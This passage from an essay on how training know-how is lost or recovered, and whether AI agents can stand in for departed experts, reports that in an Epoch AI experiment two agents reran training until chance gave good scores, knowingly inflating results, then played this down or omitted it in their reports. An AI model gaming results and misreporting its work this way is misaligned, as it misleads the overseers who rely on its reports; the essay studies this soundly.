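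Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, goes further and posts its experiments publicly as they happen, including failures. Its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model describes loss spikes that kept returning until the team changed the design of the attention blocks partway through training. When the Allen Institute for AI described OLMo 2, it also analyzed instability in its earlier runs and linked some of the spikes to documents containing long repeated sequences.

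Outsiders do use what these teams publish. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes taking a base model through mid-training and post-training on a single machine. The company trained on SmolLM3's published mid-training data and followed the conversation format in SmolLM3's recipe. Collins found no such transfer from written sources among the laser builders.

Frontier developers publish less detail, but the outlines of their methods spread quickly. Interconnects, a newsletter on model training, has collected the post-training recipes of 2026. In the recipe for MiMo Flash v2, released in January, the team trains about six specialist models and then has one model learn from them all. By June, the recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra involved repeating this process twice with more than ten specialists. Such an outline saves another team many months of trying things in the wrong order, but it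 usually includes much less about the attempts the team abandoned.

Rebuilding an old model also gets cheaper over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small public program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the original cost. In another public project, the nanoGPT speedrun, anyone can try to shorten the training of a small model, and every improvement is listed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points to one of them, an optimizer called Muon, which anyone who reads the list can use without consulting its inventors. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

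### How few people could retrain GPT-4

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked some of the engineers behind GPT-4.5 how many people it would now take to retrain GPT-4 from scratch. They said five to ten (Fedotkin, 2025, *OpenAI engineers*). The original had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's resources. One of the engineers said OpenAI had already trained a GPT-4-class model using much of what it had built for GPT-4.5. Daniel Selsam, a researcher in the same conversation, added that just knowing something can be done helps enormously, as it also did for the later bomb builders.

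If the estimate is about right, OpenAI's code and tools contained most of what hundreds of people once had to work out within about two years of that work. But nobody tested the estimate, and it describes a team of five to ten people inside OpenAI. They would have the company's software, data and computing cluster, and could ask the colleagues who built them, while a thief with GPT-4's weights would have none of this.

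The estimate also covers only a model that OpenAI had already made. According to an outside engineer's notes on *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4. Moving to a larger model created new problems that again required experienced people.

For an investigator, the most important limit is that the small team would produce a model about as capable as GPT-4, not GPT-4 itself. The team would use newer code and different data, and the new model would behave differently. If the original had an odd fault, the team could match its capability without learning what caused the fault.

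### Knowing how to train a model and knowing why it came out as it did

Collins heard of a British group that had made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, and the group gave up, unable to explain the failure. With enough trial and error they could probably have built another laser that worked, but they would not have learned what was wrong with the first one. They had the faulty device in front of them, just as a weights-only operator has the faulty model.

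A new team can relearn how to train models because the same methods tend to work for everyone. If its runs keep failing, it can vary the learning rate until they succeed, and it will end up knowing something similar to what the old team knew. But it can't relearn the history of a particular model this way. For example, if the developer replaced part of the data in the last week of pretraining because of a copyright complaint, another team could not discover that by experiment.

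Most facts of this kind are easy to put into words, so they aren't tacit in Polanyi's sense. An engineer could write "the grader for coding tasks ignored failed tests until March 9" in a few seconds. When nobody does, it is usually because the team is busy, everyone present already knows, or the bug seems harmless once fixed. The table roughly shows what could remain after everyone who knew has left.

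| What the team knew | Where a trace may remain | What a successor could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| How to keep a large run stable | Code, settings, published playbooks | Most of it, through practice and experiment |
| Why it abandoned a run | Logs and messages | When the run stopped, and perhaps why |
| That it changed the data late in training | Settings and saved versions of the data | What changed, though the reason may be lost |
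| That a reward had a bug | Scoring code, saved attempts, bug reports | The bug itself, by testing the old code |
| That someone had a suspicion and never followed it up | Usually nowhere | Nothing |

A weights-only operator has none of the records in the middle column except published playbooks, so they can hope to recover only the first of these five. A successor organization with the records could recover much more, even if the whole team had left.

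There is little public evidence on how much knowledge laboratories lose when people leave. OpenAI lost several senior researchers and executives in 2024, including its chief scientist and its chief technology officer. Its release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 shows that it could still train a very large model, but we can't tell from the release whether anyone still there could have explained a particular decision made during the training of GPT-4.

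Interviewing former staff could help a successor, but their memories are limited. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist's remark that scientists forget within six months who gave them an idea. The knowledge may also be spread across a team, so that one person knows about a change to the data, another knows about the reward, and neither has connected them. Collins later argued, according to Taber's review of his 2010 book, that a significant part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one person in it. A training team is much smaller, but someone who hired a single former member would probably still miss knowledge that the team held collectively.

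Sometimes nobody on the training team knew the cause. OpenAI's staff had designed the reward behind the goblins and were still at the company, but they found the connection only by comparing saved outputs and scores. Staff memory is most useful for suggesting where to look. If a former engineer mentions a bug in the coding grader, even an operator with only the weights can test this by giving the model tasks on which that bug would have rewarded cheating. Without the suggestion, the operator could easily run hundreds of less promising tests before thinking of that one.

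### Whether AI can replace the missing experts

An operator without experienced staff could try to use AI agents instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether agents can do research on training. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one for post-training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither agent had seen it.

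On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from combining known methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both agents also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. An operator without experts would have trouble catching this, since checking the work takes expertise.

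The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. No model in any of these tests matched the published result. This looks a little like the laser builders' trouble with written sources, although the agents may have failed for other reasons, such as stopping too early. The experiment also covers only one invention, which may have been unusually hard to match.

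MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarizes another study from the summer, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to poor judgment of what was worth publishing and a failure to abandon approaches that weren't working.

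Other evidence shows AI speeding up research a great deal. METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates that this acceleration would take something like a tenfold increase in researchers' speed, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff were around twelvefold.

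Smaller tests also support this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning program needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. OpenAI has gone further by having a model do post-training autonomously. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. In PostTrainBench, described in Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, agents had ten hours and one chip to build a post-training pipeline from scratch. They managed it, but not as well as people.

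These results conflict less than they seem to. Agents do best when a program can check their work, such as when the goal is a faster script or a higher benchmark score. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities, but when the models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ...?* (2026), none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on the organization's real tasks.

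Much of the know-how an operator lacks is for work whose results can be checked. An agent that trains a sparse autoencoder can measure its reconstruction error, and the agents that repaired ten known failures could use benchmarks to see whether they were succeeding. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to supply most of the missing technical skill fairly soon, if it doesn't already.

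Even a more capable agent needs evidence to explain a particular model's history. An agent may be right that a model flatters users because of their ratings, but the operator can't check this without records. Such questions can take a lot of evidence. METR's study of Anthropic drew on internal training data and interviews with staff, and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's gains also came at a company where agents and researchers have the records and can question each other about them.

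AI agents leave transcripts of their work, which could make the history of future models easier to recover. In Epoch AI's experiment, the transcripts contained the repeated runs that the agents played down or left out of their reports. A developer that lets agents run its training and keeps every transcript would have a fuller record than Meta's logbook, including reasons that human engineers might never have written down. A successor could search those transcripts after every employee had left, if it inherited them along with the weights.
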